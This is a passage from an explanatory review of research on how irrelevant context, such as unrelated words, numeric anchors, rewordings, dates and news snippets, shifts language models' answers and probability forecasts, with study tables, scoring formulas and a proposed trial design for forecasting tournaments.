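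In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how entrainment depends on a model's size. They used older models that had only been pretrained, with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows how much the logit of the earlier word rose, with examples for a question about the capital of Germany.

| Text before the question | Word that became more likely | Smallest model | Largest model |
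|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | +9.69 | +2.30 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | +7.06 | +3.90 |
| "Calculator." | Calculator | +0.82 | +1.97 |

Larger models were much less influenced by a false statement but more influenced by a random word. Only the random word is strictly irrelevant, since a false statement about Germany's capital is misleading evidence about the answer. In the largest model, a random word also lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.21, so the odds of the model producing that word rather than the correct answer rose by a factor of $e^{2.18}$, or almost 9. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at rejecting claims that conflict with facts they have learned, and that a random word contains no claim to reject.

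Entrainment also affects whole sentences. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that including a sentence in the prompt raised its probability as the answer to a different question. A true but irrelevant statement, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 79% to 45%. The version post-trained to follow instructions fell only from 79% to 73%.

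That result need not conflict with the rise in instability that Zhang and colleagues found after post-training, because the two experiments measured different things. Liu and Chu measured the average loss of accuracy after a sentence that resembles an answer, while Zhang and colleagues used gibberish and counted changes in both directions. A model that has only been pretrained may continue the pattern with another sentence about France, and learning to answer questions would correct that, but gibberish contains no such pattern to continue.

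Researchers have traced entrainment, like part of sycophancy, to particular attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Niu and colleagues found 36 heads out of 1,024 that mattered for questions about capital cities. Switching off those heads moved the misleading city back down to about 1,290th place. Different kinds of question yielded different heads, so they concluded that the heads are specific to the task. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested the same model on 19 kinds of relation and found that the heads overlapped considerably. On average, switching off 80 heads chosen for all the relations together counteracted the misleading word slightly better than switching off 80 chosen for the relation in question.

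### Why copying cannot be the whole cause

Zhang and colleagues argue that copying alone does not account for the instability they found, because it does not easily explain the gibberish results. Entrainment raises the probability of tokens that are already in the prompt, and made-up words share almost no tokens with the answers. For example, putting "grfogdm" in the prompt should make "grfogdm" more likely, not "Napoli".

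The changes in answers were uncorrelated across the eight models, which suggests that copying words from the irrelevant passages was not the main cause. All eight models saw the same ten passages, so copying should have favoured similar tokens in each model and disturbed some of the same questions. Copying also doesn't obviously explain why accuracy rose on about as many questions as it fell.

A more general explanation is that gibberish acts as noise, as a change of date can, and shifts the model between nearly tied answers. That would fit the effect's link with uncertainty and its lack of a consistent direction, but nobody has traced the effect of gibberish inside a model the way Niu and colleagues traced entrainment.

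For forecasts, the two causes would call for different tests. General disturbance could move a forecast either way, so a tester would need to try many passages and measure the absolute size of the shifts. Entrainment should move it in a predictable direction. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and "No" 70%, and a series of earlier "yes" answers adds 0.5 to the logit of "Yes", the forecast would rise to 41%. A tester could check for this by running the forecast twice after the same unrelated questions, worded first so that every correct answer is yes and then so that every correct answer is no. If the model writes its forecast as a number, any number in the earlier text might become more likely to appear as the forecast.

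## Do irrelevant numbers pull estimates towards them?

An irrelevant number in a prompt can pull a model's estimate towards it. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*, and the number is the *anchor*. Older models often anchored about as much as people do. Some current models barely respond to a number that the prompt describes as random, but the experiment that found this used many questions whose answers the models already knew. Most of this evidence comes from estimates of facts. Experiments on forecasts have mainly used informative numbers, such as market prices.

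### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) gives the median estimate as 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65.

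The *anchoring index* divides the change in the estimate by the change in the anchor:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{median after high anchor} - \text{median after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}.$$

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors, and a negative index means the higher anchor produced the lower estimate. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual index for people at 0.4 to 0.6.

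Researchers test models in two formats. In a *comparison test*, which follows Tversky and Kahneman, they ask the model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then ask it to estimate how many there are. In an *unrelated-number test*, they put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican.

Mentioning a number in a comparison test can be evidence about the answer, so an effect on the estimate isn't necessarily an error. Huang and colleagues wrote comparison questions with anchors between half and twice the true value, so a model with no idea of the answer would usually improve its estimate by moving towards them. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem by using a wheel to choose the number.

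### How strongly numbers pull models

Huang and colleagues wrote SynAnchors, a set of 60 comparison questions and 40 unrelated-number questions on topics that models were unlikely to have memorised. They tested 11 models, usually with 100 answers to each version of a question. A comparison question counted as anchored if the answers after the two anchors differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. An unrelated-number question counted as anchored if the number changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average.

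| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Larger models and those that reasoned step by step were less susceptible, especially to unrelated numbers.

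These figures may overstate the pull. The 20% threshold applies to the average absolute difference between pairs of single answers, which is above zero even when the irrelevant number has no effect, because answers vary randomly. If a model's answers to an unchanged prompt have a standard deviation of 18% of their average, two of them will differ by about 20% on average. The significance test makes it unlikely that random variation alone would count as anchoring, but a tiny real shift in noisy answers could still pass both checks. Huang and colleagues also ignored the direction of the shift in both formats, so a question could count as anchored when the model's answers moved away from the number.

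Valencia-Clavijo kept the direction of the shifts and used token probabilities to avoid sampling noise. Six small open models, none newer than 2024, were given a number said to come from a wheel or similar device, then a comparison question, then a request for an estimate. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and took the expected value. Each model got five questions about groups of UN members, such as Asian countries, with two pairs of anchors per question. The anchors in each pair were 55 percentage points apart, so dividing the average shift by 55 gives an anchoring index.

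| Model | Average shift, in points | Range over ten tests | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 24.3 | 11.6 to 35.7 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.4 | −5.9 to 53.3 | 0.41 |
| Falcon 1B | 21.4 | 13.2 to 29.2 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 7.4 | 4.3 to 10.6 | 0.13 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 0.10 |

Phi-2 came closest to showing no effect. When the anchor for South American countries rose from 10 to 65, its estimate rose only from 31.5% to 33.0%. Llama 2's estimates moved in the opposite direction to the anchor in two of the ten tests. For English-speaking countries, its estimate fell from 67% to 62% when the anchor rose. But its estimate for the original question about African countries jumped from 0.1% to 63%, a larger change than in the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo left that question out of the rankings because models may have seen it in training. An average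 index is therefore a poor guide to how an anchor will affect a single answer. Each question also had only one wording, which may have contributed to these swings.

### Confidence and susceptibility

Whether a model resists an anchor seems to depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

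Part of the reason may be that, as with gibberish, the same change in the logits moves a probability further when it is near 50% than when it is extreme. Susceptibility at low confidence is worrying for forecasts, because the model should usually be unsure of the outcome. But a model can be unsure of an outcome and still be sure of its probability. For example, it can be certain that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and an anchor might then have little effect on the number it writes.

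### Tracing the pull inside a model

Owusu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model through which an anchor influences its answers. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the anchors were 15 and 49. They put one of the anchors in a sentence about a slot machine, and in a control prompt they replaced the number with a string of X's.

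The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each before and after training to follow instructions. On average, anchors pulled all four models' estimates in the expected direction. The gap between estimates after high and low anchors was 0.34 of the range of options for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 0.25 for the original Qwen model, and below 0.1 for both Llama models.

To trace the effect, they used the difference between two logits:

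$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct option}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor's option}).$$

A lower $m$ means that the anchor's option competes more strongly with the correct one. *Attribution patching* then estimates how much each internal component contributes to the change in $m$:

1. Run the model on the control prompt and the anchored prompt, and record each component's activation $a$ (its numerical output) both times.
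2. Calculate the gradient $\partial m/\partial a$, which is how much $m$ changes for a small change in that activation.
3. Multiply the two: $(a_{\text{anchored}} - a_{\text{control}}) \times \partial m/\partial a$.
4. Rank the components by the size of the result and keep the highest. These form a *circuit*.

For example, if the anchor raises an activation from 2 to 5 and each unit of increase lowers $m$ by 0.1, the estimated contribution is −0.3. This method is approximate, but it is much faster than replacing each activation in turn and rerunning the model. The most accurate version scored the connections between components instead of the components, and averaged the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

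Owusu and colleagues tested each circuit by running the control prompt and replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from the anchored prompt. Suppose $m$ is 4 under the control prompt, 1 when they replace every activation, and 3.4 when they spare the circuit. The circuit then recovers 80% of the gap. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best method recovered 92 to 97% of the gap when it selected connections, but only 60 to 71% when it selected whole components. Some of that advantage comes from the finer selection that connections allow, but the result still suggests that the anchor's influence travels along particular connections and does not come from a few faulty components.

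Within each model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections. A circuit found with one anchor worked nearly as well for the other. The circuits differed more between model families, with the most important connections mostly in the earlier layers of Llama but in the middle and later layers of Qwen. Huang and colleagues previously traced anchoring to early layers, but they examined only Llama 3.1 8B, so their result may not apply to other families.

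Instruction tuning also changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the original Qwen model recovered 92% of the gap. When Owusu and colleagues instead chose connections by their ranking in the tuned version, they recovered only 29% in the original model. Disabling a circuit found in one version of a model might therefore do little in another.

The multiple-choice format affects these results. The tuned Qwen model's answers moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options, where on average they moved away from the anchor. Contextual entrainment, the tendency to repeat tokens from the prompt, may also explain part of the pull, since the anchor was always one of the options. It is unknown whether the same connections matter when a model writes a forecast.

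### The same number from a random source and a reliable one

A model that ignored every number in its prompt would have an anchoring index of 0, but it would also ignore evidence. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models ignore irrelevant numbers but still use relevant ones. For each of 50 factual questions, one prompt attributed a number to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. The anchors were 1.5 times too high or too low.

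Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so that it measures proportional changes. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so an index of 0.49 means that estimates after the high anchor were $2.25^{0.49}$, or about 1.49, times those after the low one. These are the indices when the models gave a single estimate:

| Model | Number described as random | Number from a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
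| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.95 | −0.37 |

GPT-6.1 and Sonnet clearly distinguished between the two sources. The figures for the last two models are too imprecise to interpret. For example, gpt-oss-120b's 95% confidence interval for the random number runs from −0.94 to 0.98.

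Both anchors were wrong, so Gemini's high setting was not necessarily unresponsive when it ignored them. A model that could already answer correctly would have been right to do so. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 gave the correct answer 80% of the time and Sonnet 70%. If the main questions were similar, these two models must sometimes have replaced a correct answer with a false one from the "reliable" source, because changes on the other questions alone could hardly produce indices of 0.43 and 0.49. Their ability to answer correctly also makes their resistance to random numbers less impressive, and it would not protect them on a forecast.

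In another of Jhang's experiments, which used a recommendation instead of a number, models gave the probability that one of two everyday options was better for someone. When the prompt said that the default was random, switching it from one option to the other changed the average probability by less than 2 points for every model. Switching an informed adviser's recommendation changed it by more than 5 points.

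### When the number is a market price

Forecasters should usually take the price in a prediction market seriously. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used 856 markets on whether a company would say a certain word in its next earnings call, a conference call with investors. Each contract paid out if the word appeared in the transcript, so its price a week before the call served as the market's probability.

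GPT-5.1 made forecasts from prompts containing different information. In one version, the prompt simply included the market price. In another, Kim and colleagues told the model to treat the price as a prior probability and update it using news and the transcript of the previous call, a method they call *Market-Conditioned Prompting*.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
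| Model with no news, transcript or price | 0.264 | 19.9 |
| Model with news and transcript | 0.199 | 9.3 |
| The same, plus the price as plain text | 0.167 | 7.1 |
| The same, with the price as a prior to update | 0.147 | 5.1 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 6.5 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.139 | 6.7 |

Telling the model how to use the price improved its forecasts, but they were still less accurate than the price. In the 70 cases where the forecast and the price favoured different outcomes, the price was closer to the truth 42 times. Kim and colleagues report that the mixture in the last row was more accurate than the market, but only by 0.001. If the mixture typically differed from the price by 3 points, chance alone could easily produce that 0.001 advantage.

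Models given market prices often make estimates close to those prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found this for most of the models it tested, although they tended to be more cautious than the market about outcomes priced as almost certain.

Starting from an informative number does not always make an estimate more accurate. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, had 13 models forecast companies' earnings per share, either directly or by adjusting the analysts' average forecast. Starting from the average raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the error against the earnings that companies later reported. The average is always within the analysts' range, so the models' adjustments moved the other 40.5% of forecasts outside it.

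None of these forecasting experiments shows whether a model follows a price because the price is evidence or just because it is a number in the prompt. A sound test would need both relevant and irrelevant numbers. Suppose a model gives a bill a 40% chance of passing. Its forecast should rise if the prompt adds that an active prediction market puts the chance at 70%, but not if it adds that a slot machine stopped on 70. The model is anchoring if its forecast rises to 55% in both cases, and ignoring the market if it stays at 40% in both.

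## What do studies on forecasting-tournament questions show?

Forecasting tournaments provide little evidence of how stable AI forecasts are, though they measure accuracy well. An entrant usually submits one probability per question, so the results don't show how its answer would have changed if the prompt had included a different date or an unrelated paragraph. Experiments that give models the same tournament questions under several prompts are better evidence of stability. In the largest of these, most prompts hardly changed average accuracy and a few reduced it, although individual forecasts seem to have changed a good deal.

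### How the tournaments keep score

ForecastBench uses two kinds of yes-or-no question. Software generates *dataset questions* from records such as share prices and temperatures, while *market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Epoch AI describes its scale, a Brier Index adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, on which 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. Leaving the adjustment aside, those three points fit the formula

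$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right).$$

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives the best AI system an index of 75.8 on market questions and a Brier score of about 0.059.

The organisers compare AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, gathers news and combines several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. But the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's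 *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed 2024 baseline. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI bots and people on the same live questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 questions from early 2026, of which ten professional forecasters answered 99. If an event happens, and the bot team gave it probability $b$ and the professionals $h$, the bots' score is

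$$100 \ln(b/h).$$

A score of zero means equal accuracy. The ten best bots, combined into a team, averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The previous year's bot team averaged about −20. Nine of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

Metaculus also enters 65 bots of its own, which share one prompt but use different models or search tools. The prompt gives today's date and tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Both are kinds of context that can change a model's answers, but every bot gets them, so comparing the bots can't show their effect. Each bot also runs the prompt five times and submits only a combined forecast, so the submissions don't show how much the five answers differed.

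A system can give stable forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions just by copying the market price. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive this price along with the question. By August 2026, 442 of them had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after correction for the number of tests. A system that copied the price would therefore have outscored most entrants while ignoring everything else in its prompt, relevant or not.

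### Why a good score can hide unstable forecasts

Suppose irrelevant context adds an error $e$ to a forecast $p$. The error averages zero whatever the outcome $o$ turns out to be, and its variance is $v$. The expected squared error is then

$$E[(p+e-o)^2] = (p-o)^2 + 2(p-o)E[e] + E[e^2] = (p-o)^2 + v.$$

The Brier score therefore rises by exactly $v$, however good or bad the original forecast was. An error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points costs 0.0025. That is small beside most published gaps:

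- In July 2026, superforecasters had a Brier Index of 69.3 and the fourth-ranked system 67.7, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. By the formula above, the gap is about 0.010 in Brier score. Random error would need a standard deviation of 10 points to cost as much.
- On market questions earlier in 2026, Good Judgment put superforecasters at about 0.039 and the best AI system at 0.059. That gap of 0.020 corresponds to an error of 14 points.
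- The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated in October 2025 that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. An error of 5 points would cost two months of progress.

Gaps between neighbouring AI models can be much smaller. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), OpenAI's o3 led o3-pro by only 0.003 on 334 Metaculus questions. Each score had a standard error of about 0.01, so comparing the two scores would not detect that gap or a worsening of 0.0025.

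Comparing forecasts on the same questions removes some of the chance variation, but not enough to detect the effect of a 5-point error with 100 questions. If two systems with Brier scores of about 0.10 were identical except that one had this error, the difference between their squared errors on any one question would have a standard deviation of about 0.032. Over 100 questions, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.003, which is larger than the increase in Brier score caused by the error. That increase would reach twice its standard error at about 650 questions. Measuring the instability directly takes far fewer questions. If sampling noise were negligible, asking one system the same 100 questions twice, each time with a randomly chosen irrelevant context, would estimate $v$ to within about 14%.

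Metaculus' logarithmic score penalises the same error more heavily when an event is unlikely. For a forecaster whose forecasts are right on average, a small error costs about

$$\frac{100\,v}{2p(1-p)}$$

points. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that is 0.5 points at a probability of 50% and 1.4 points at 10%. The second figure exceeds the bot team's average deficit of 1.25 points, but it is still well inside the margin of error. The team's forecast on yes-or-no questions was also the median of its members' forecasts, which would have cancelled much of any single bot's error.

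### Thirty-eight prompts on the same questions

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They tested a plain control prompt, which asked for a probability, and 37 variations on it. Each model answered each version once, at a temperature of zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at every step. The table shows how some of the variations changed the Brier score compared with the control. Positive numbers mean less accurate forecasts.

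| Prompt | What it changed | Average change | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the forecast matters a great deal to the user | Irrelevant appeal | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| Offers a tip | Irrelevant appeal | +0.002 | 0.137 |
| Gives the model a short superforecaster persona | Role | −0.006 | 0.114 |
| Uses frequencies | Method | −0.019 | 0.114 |
| Asks for Bayesian reasoning | Method | +0.025 | 0.172 |
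| Asks for several answers, then a choice between them | Method | +0.028 | 0.153 |

Only the last two prompts differed detectably from the control in the main analysis, which accounted for differences between questions and models. A simpler analysis also found small benefits from three prompts, including the one about frequencies.

The right-hand column shows stability better than the averages do. Most of these forecasts were near 50%, where a 10-point move changes the squared error by about 0.10, up or down depending on the outcome. The tip carries no evidence about the event, and neither does the appeal to the user's feelings, yet the standard deviation of 0.137 for the tip implies that forecasts with and without it typically differed by about 14 points. Forecasts with and without the appeal typically differed by about 9 points.

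The tip may not have caused all of that movement. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't run the control prompt a second time, so we don't know how much the forecasts would have varied with the same prompt. Any change of wording can also change a model's written answer, even at a temperature of zero. Still, the whole difference would have affected someone relying on one of those forecasts, whatever its cause.

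The average score hardly changed even though the forecasts moved a lot, probably because the control forecasts contained about as much random error as the others. Comparing the two scores can't reveal error that is present in both sets. If the tip had instead added 14 points of random error to otherwise steady forecasts, the score should have risen by about 0.019. It rose by 0.002, and the upper end of a rough 95% confidence interval is only 0.016.

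The prompts that reduced accuracy changed the method of forecasting and left the evidence the same. The Bayesian prompt told models to start from a prior probability and update it with specific information. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of this calculation without doing it properly. Their forecasts also became more extreme, averaging 19.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. But a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts almost as far from 50% (17.2 points) without harming accuracy, so extremity alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy.

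In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The only detectable effect was again harmful. A prompt that superforecasters wrote to elicit the odds of the event under several related assumptions raised the Brier score by 0.023. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that prompts labelled "Bayesian" also did worse in both of its rounds of prompt testing, though the samples were small.

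Gains from a better prompt can be just as hard to carry over to another model or a live tournament. In 2025, Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, used an automated search to find improved prompts. On test questions, GPT-4.1 scored 21.5 with the best new prompt and 15.0 with the original, where higher is better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.3 with the same new prompt and 20.3 with the original. The margins of error were wide. When Metaculus entered GPT-4.1 in a live tournament later that year, the model averaged 2.76 points with the optimised prompt and 4.71 with the original, over about 350 questions. One possible reason is that the search had rewarded agreement with Metaculus users' forecasts rather than with the actual outcomes.

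### A fictional script based on the same news

Lu changed the task much more drastically. Twelve models answered 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, each with up to 30 news summaries. In one version, Lu asked for a probability directly. In the other, the model had to write a scene in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the question on the day it resolves. The news was identical. These are the Brier scores for five of the models, on the main set of 334 questions and a separate set of 130 for which Lu collected the news as each question opened:

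| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, script | Second set, direct | Second set, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

The script made 11 of the 12 models less accurate on the main set and 10 of them less accurate on the second. On the main set, o3 lost as much accuracy as a random error of 25 points would cause. It lost much less on the second set, so the size of the effect on o3 is uncertain.

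The script altered the task, so this isn't a failure to ignore irrelevant context. The script set the scene on the date of the outcome, and its instructions said the two experts were never wrong. Lu added this because some scripts had them regretting a bad prediction. A model writing such a scene may choose a number that suits the story instead of its own best estimate. The two Claude models, for instance, tended to give about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. To test the fictional text as irrelevant context, a researcher could put the same scene, without a number, before the question and then ask directly for the model's own probability.

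Lu also concludes that human experts were far more accurate than o3, but compares the experts' median score with o3's average score. The median of the experts' scores on individual questions was 0.0225, and o3's average over questions was 0.135. The experts' average, on a subset of 157 questions, was 0.157.

### When the added text is news

Relevant news should change a forecast, but many of the changes in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* made the forecasts worse. Four models, including GPT-5, answered 150 questions from 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created. The table gives the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct, averaged over the four models. Each category has 25 questions.

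| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all categories, accuracy fell from 64% to 62% with news. GPT-5 was the only model that improved, rising from 63% to 66%. With so few questions, some of the differences between categories could be due to chance.

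The paper's Brier scores are less reliable than these percentages. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If it had answered yes when its probability of yes was above 50% and no when it was below, the score could not have exceeded 0.34, because the squared error is at most 0.25 for a forecast on the right side of 50% and at most 1 for any other. The likely cause is the prompt's use of the word "confidence". The model may have reported its confidence in its own answer, whether yes or no, while the scoring treated that number as the probability of yes.

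Some of the mistakes happened because a model weighed relevant news badly. One model correctly answered no, without news, when asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. After it read about record highs and optimistic analysts, it answered yes, with a probability of 54%.

Another mistake was much closer to an effect of irrelevant context. The question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme and answered yes. The search then returned snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered no because registration for the show opens earlier, although the show's dates have no bearing on the programme's. A forecasting system that searches the web will often collect irrelevant text like this in ordinary use, but one example isn't enough to tell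 how often it changes a forecast.

### Does a reworded question get the same probability?

Paleka and colleagues tested rewording directly, as one of ten checks of whether forecasts are consistent with each other. They took questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, and generated others from news articles. For each check, they combined these into hundreds of sets of logically related questions. All the events happened after the models' training data ended.

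The table below gives the correlation between each kind of inconsistency and the Brier score across the forecasters tested. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The last column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini broke each rule on platform questions by more than the tolerance, a gap equivalent to giving the same event 50% and then 60%. Both the correlations and this column use the arbitrage metric, which is the profit a trader could guarantee from the inconsistency.

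| Rule for consistent forecasts | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| "A and B" is no more likely than either, and at least A plus B minus 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
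| "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| A times "B, given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| A equals the weighted average of A given B and A given not-B | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |

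Of the ten checks, the paraphrase check comes closest to testing irrelevant context, although it rewords the question rather than adding to it. On platform questions, o1-mini's average violation was 0.07, the score for a forecast that moves from 37% to 63%. Sampling noise contributed to this, but Paleka and colleagues didn't ask the original question repeatedly, so its share is unknown. Near 50%, noise alone would produce as many violations as o1-mini had only if its answers to a single wording had a standard deviation of about 12 points. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question's meaning slightly, despite an automatic check.

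Stability under rewording was a weak predictor of accuracy. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.57 on platform questions and only 0.13 on news questions. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated with the same scores about as strongly on platform questions (0.55) and more strongly on news questions (0.38). Better models may just be better at handling paraphrases, forecasting and answering general-knowledge questions.

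The rule about conditional probabilities was a much better guide, perhaps partly because a forecaster can't satisfy it by being unresponsive. Paleka and colleagues note that a program that always answers 50% passes the paraphrase check perfectly. It fails the conditional check, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second given the first imply a 25% chance of both.

These results come from a few models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the correlations are imprecise and the violation rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models. Paleka and colleagues also found that adjusting forecasts for consistency did not reliably make them more accurate.

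### What a randomised trial would look like

Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus appears to have randomised irrelevant context. Metaculus could run a paired experiment with little change to its bots, which already combine a question, a news summary and a fixed set of instructions. It would search for news once per question and use the same summary in every version of the prompt. Some versions would add a randomly chosen irrelevant passage, such as a recipe, and one would add a real news item that independent forecasters expect to raise the probability. Metaculus could collect ten answers to each version, compare the forecasts immediately, and compare their Brier scores once the outcome is known.

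One tournament would have enough questions for the trial, and the outcomes of its live questions couldn't be in the models' training data. GPT-5.4's repeated answers to Polymarket questions had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the standard deviation is 4 points here too, and the true effects vary by 5 points between questions, then 297 questions would give the average signed shift a standard error of 0.3 points. The trial would probably detect an average shift of 1 point, so it wouldn't have to wait for any questions to resolve.

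Testing outside entrants would require a different design, because the organisers see only their final forecasts. The organisers could add an irrelevant sentence to the background text given to a random half of the bots, chosen anew for each question so that no bot is disadvantaged overall. This would test complete systems, including those that might search the web for the irrelevant detail. It would measure the average effect across bots, but not how far any one bot's forecast moved on a given question.

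## What reduces unwanted sensitivity, and at what cost?

Developers can clean up the prompt, let the model reason for longer, average several forecasts, or train the model to ignore irrelevant details. Each method has reduced sensitivity in at least some experiments, most of which tested benchmark answers. Training has the most serious drawback, because a model that learns to ignore context may also ignore evidence.

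### Cleaning up the prompt

The simplest remedy is to delete the irrelevant detail. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise anyone who evaluates a model to remove the date from the system prompt, or to use one fixed date and report it. Either step makes results repeatable, but the model is still sensitive to the date. No date was reliably better than the others, so a fixed date keeps the same arbitrary errors every day.

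Other prompt details would still affect accuracy if the date were removed. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the coefficient of variation in accuracy was 0.75% when the answer options were reordered, 0.78% when the date changed, and 0.78% when the system prompt was reworded. If the three effects were independent, their combined variation would be 1.33%, and removing the date would reduce it only to 1.08%.

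A forecasting model often needs the date as well. It can't judge, for example, whether parliament will pass a bill by 30 June without knowing how much time is left. The developer can then at least state the date once, always in the same place and format.

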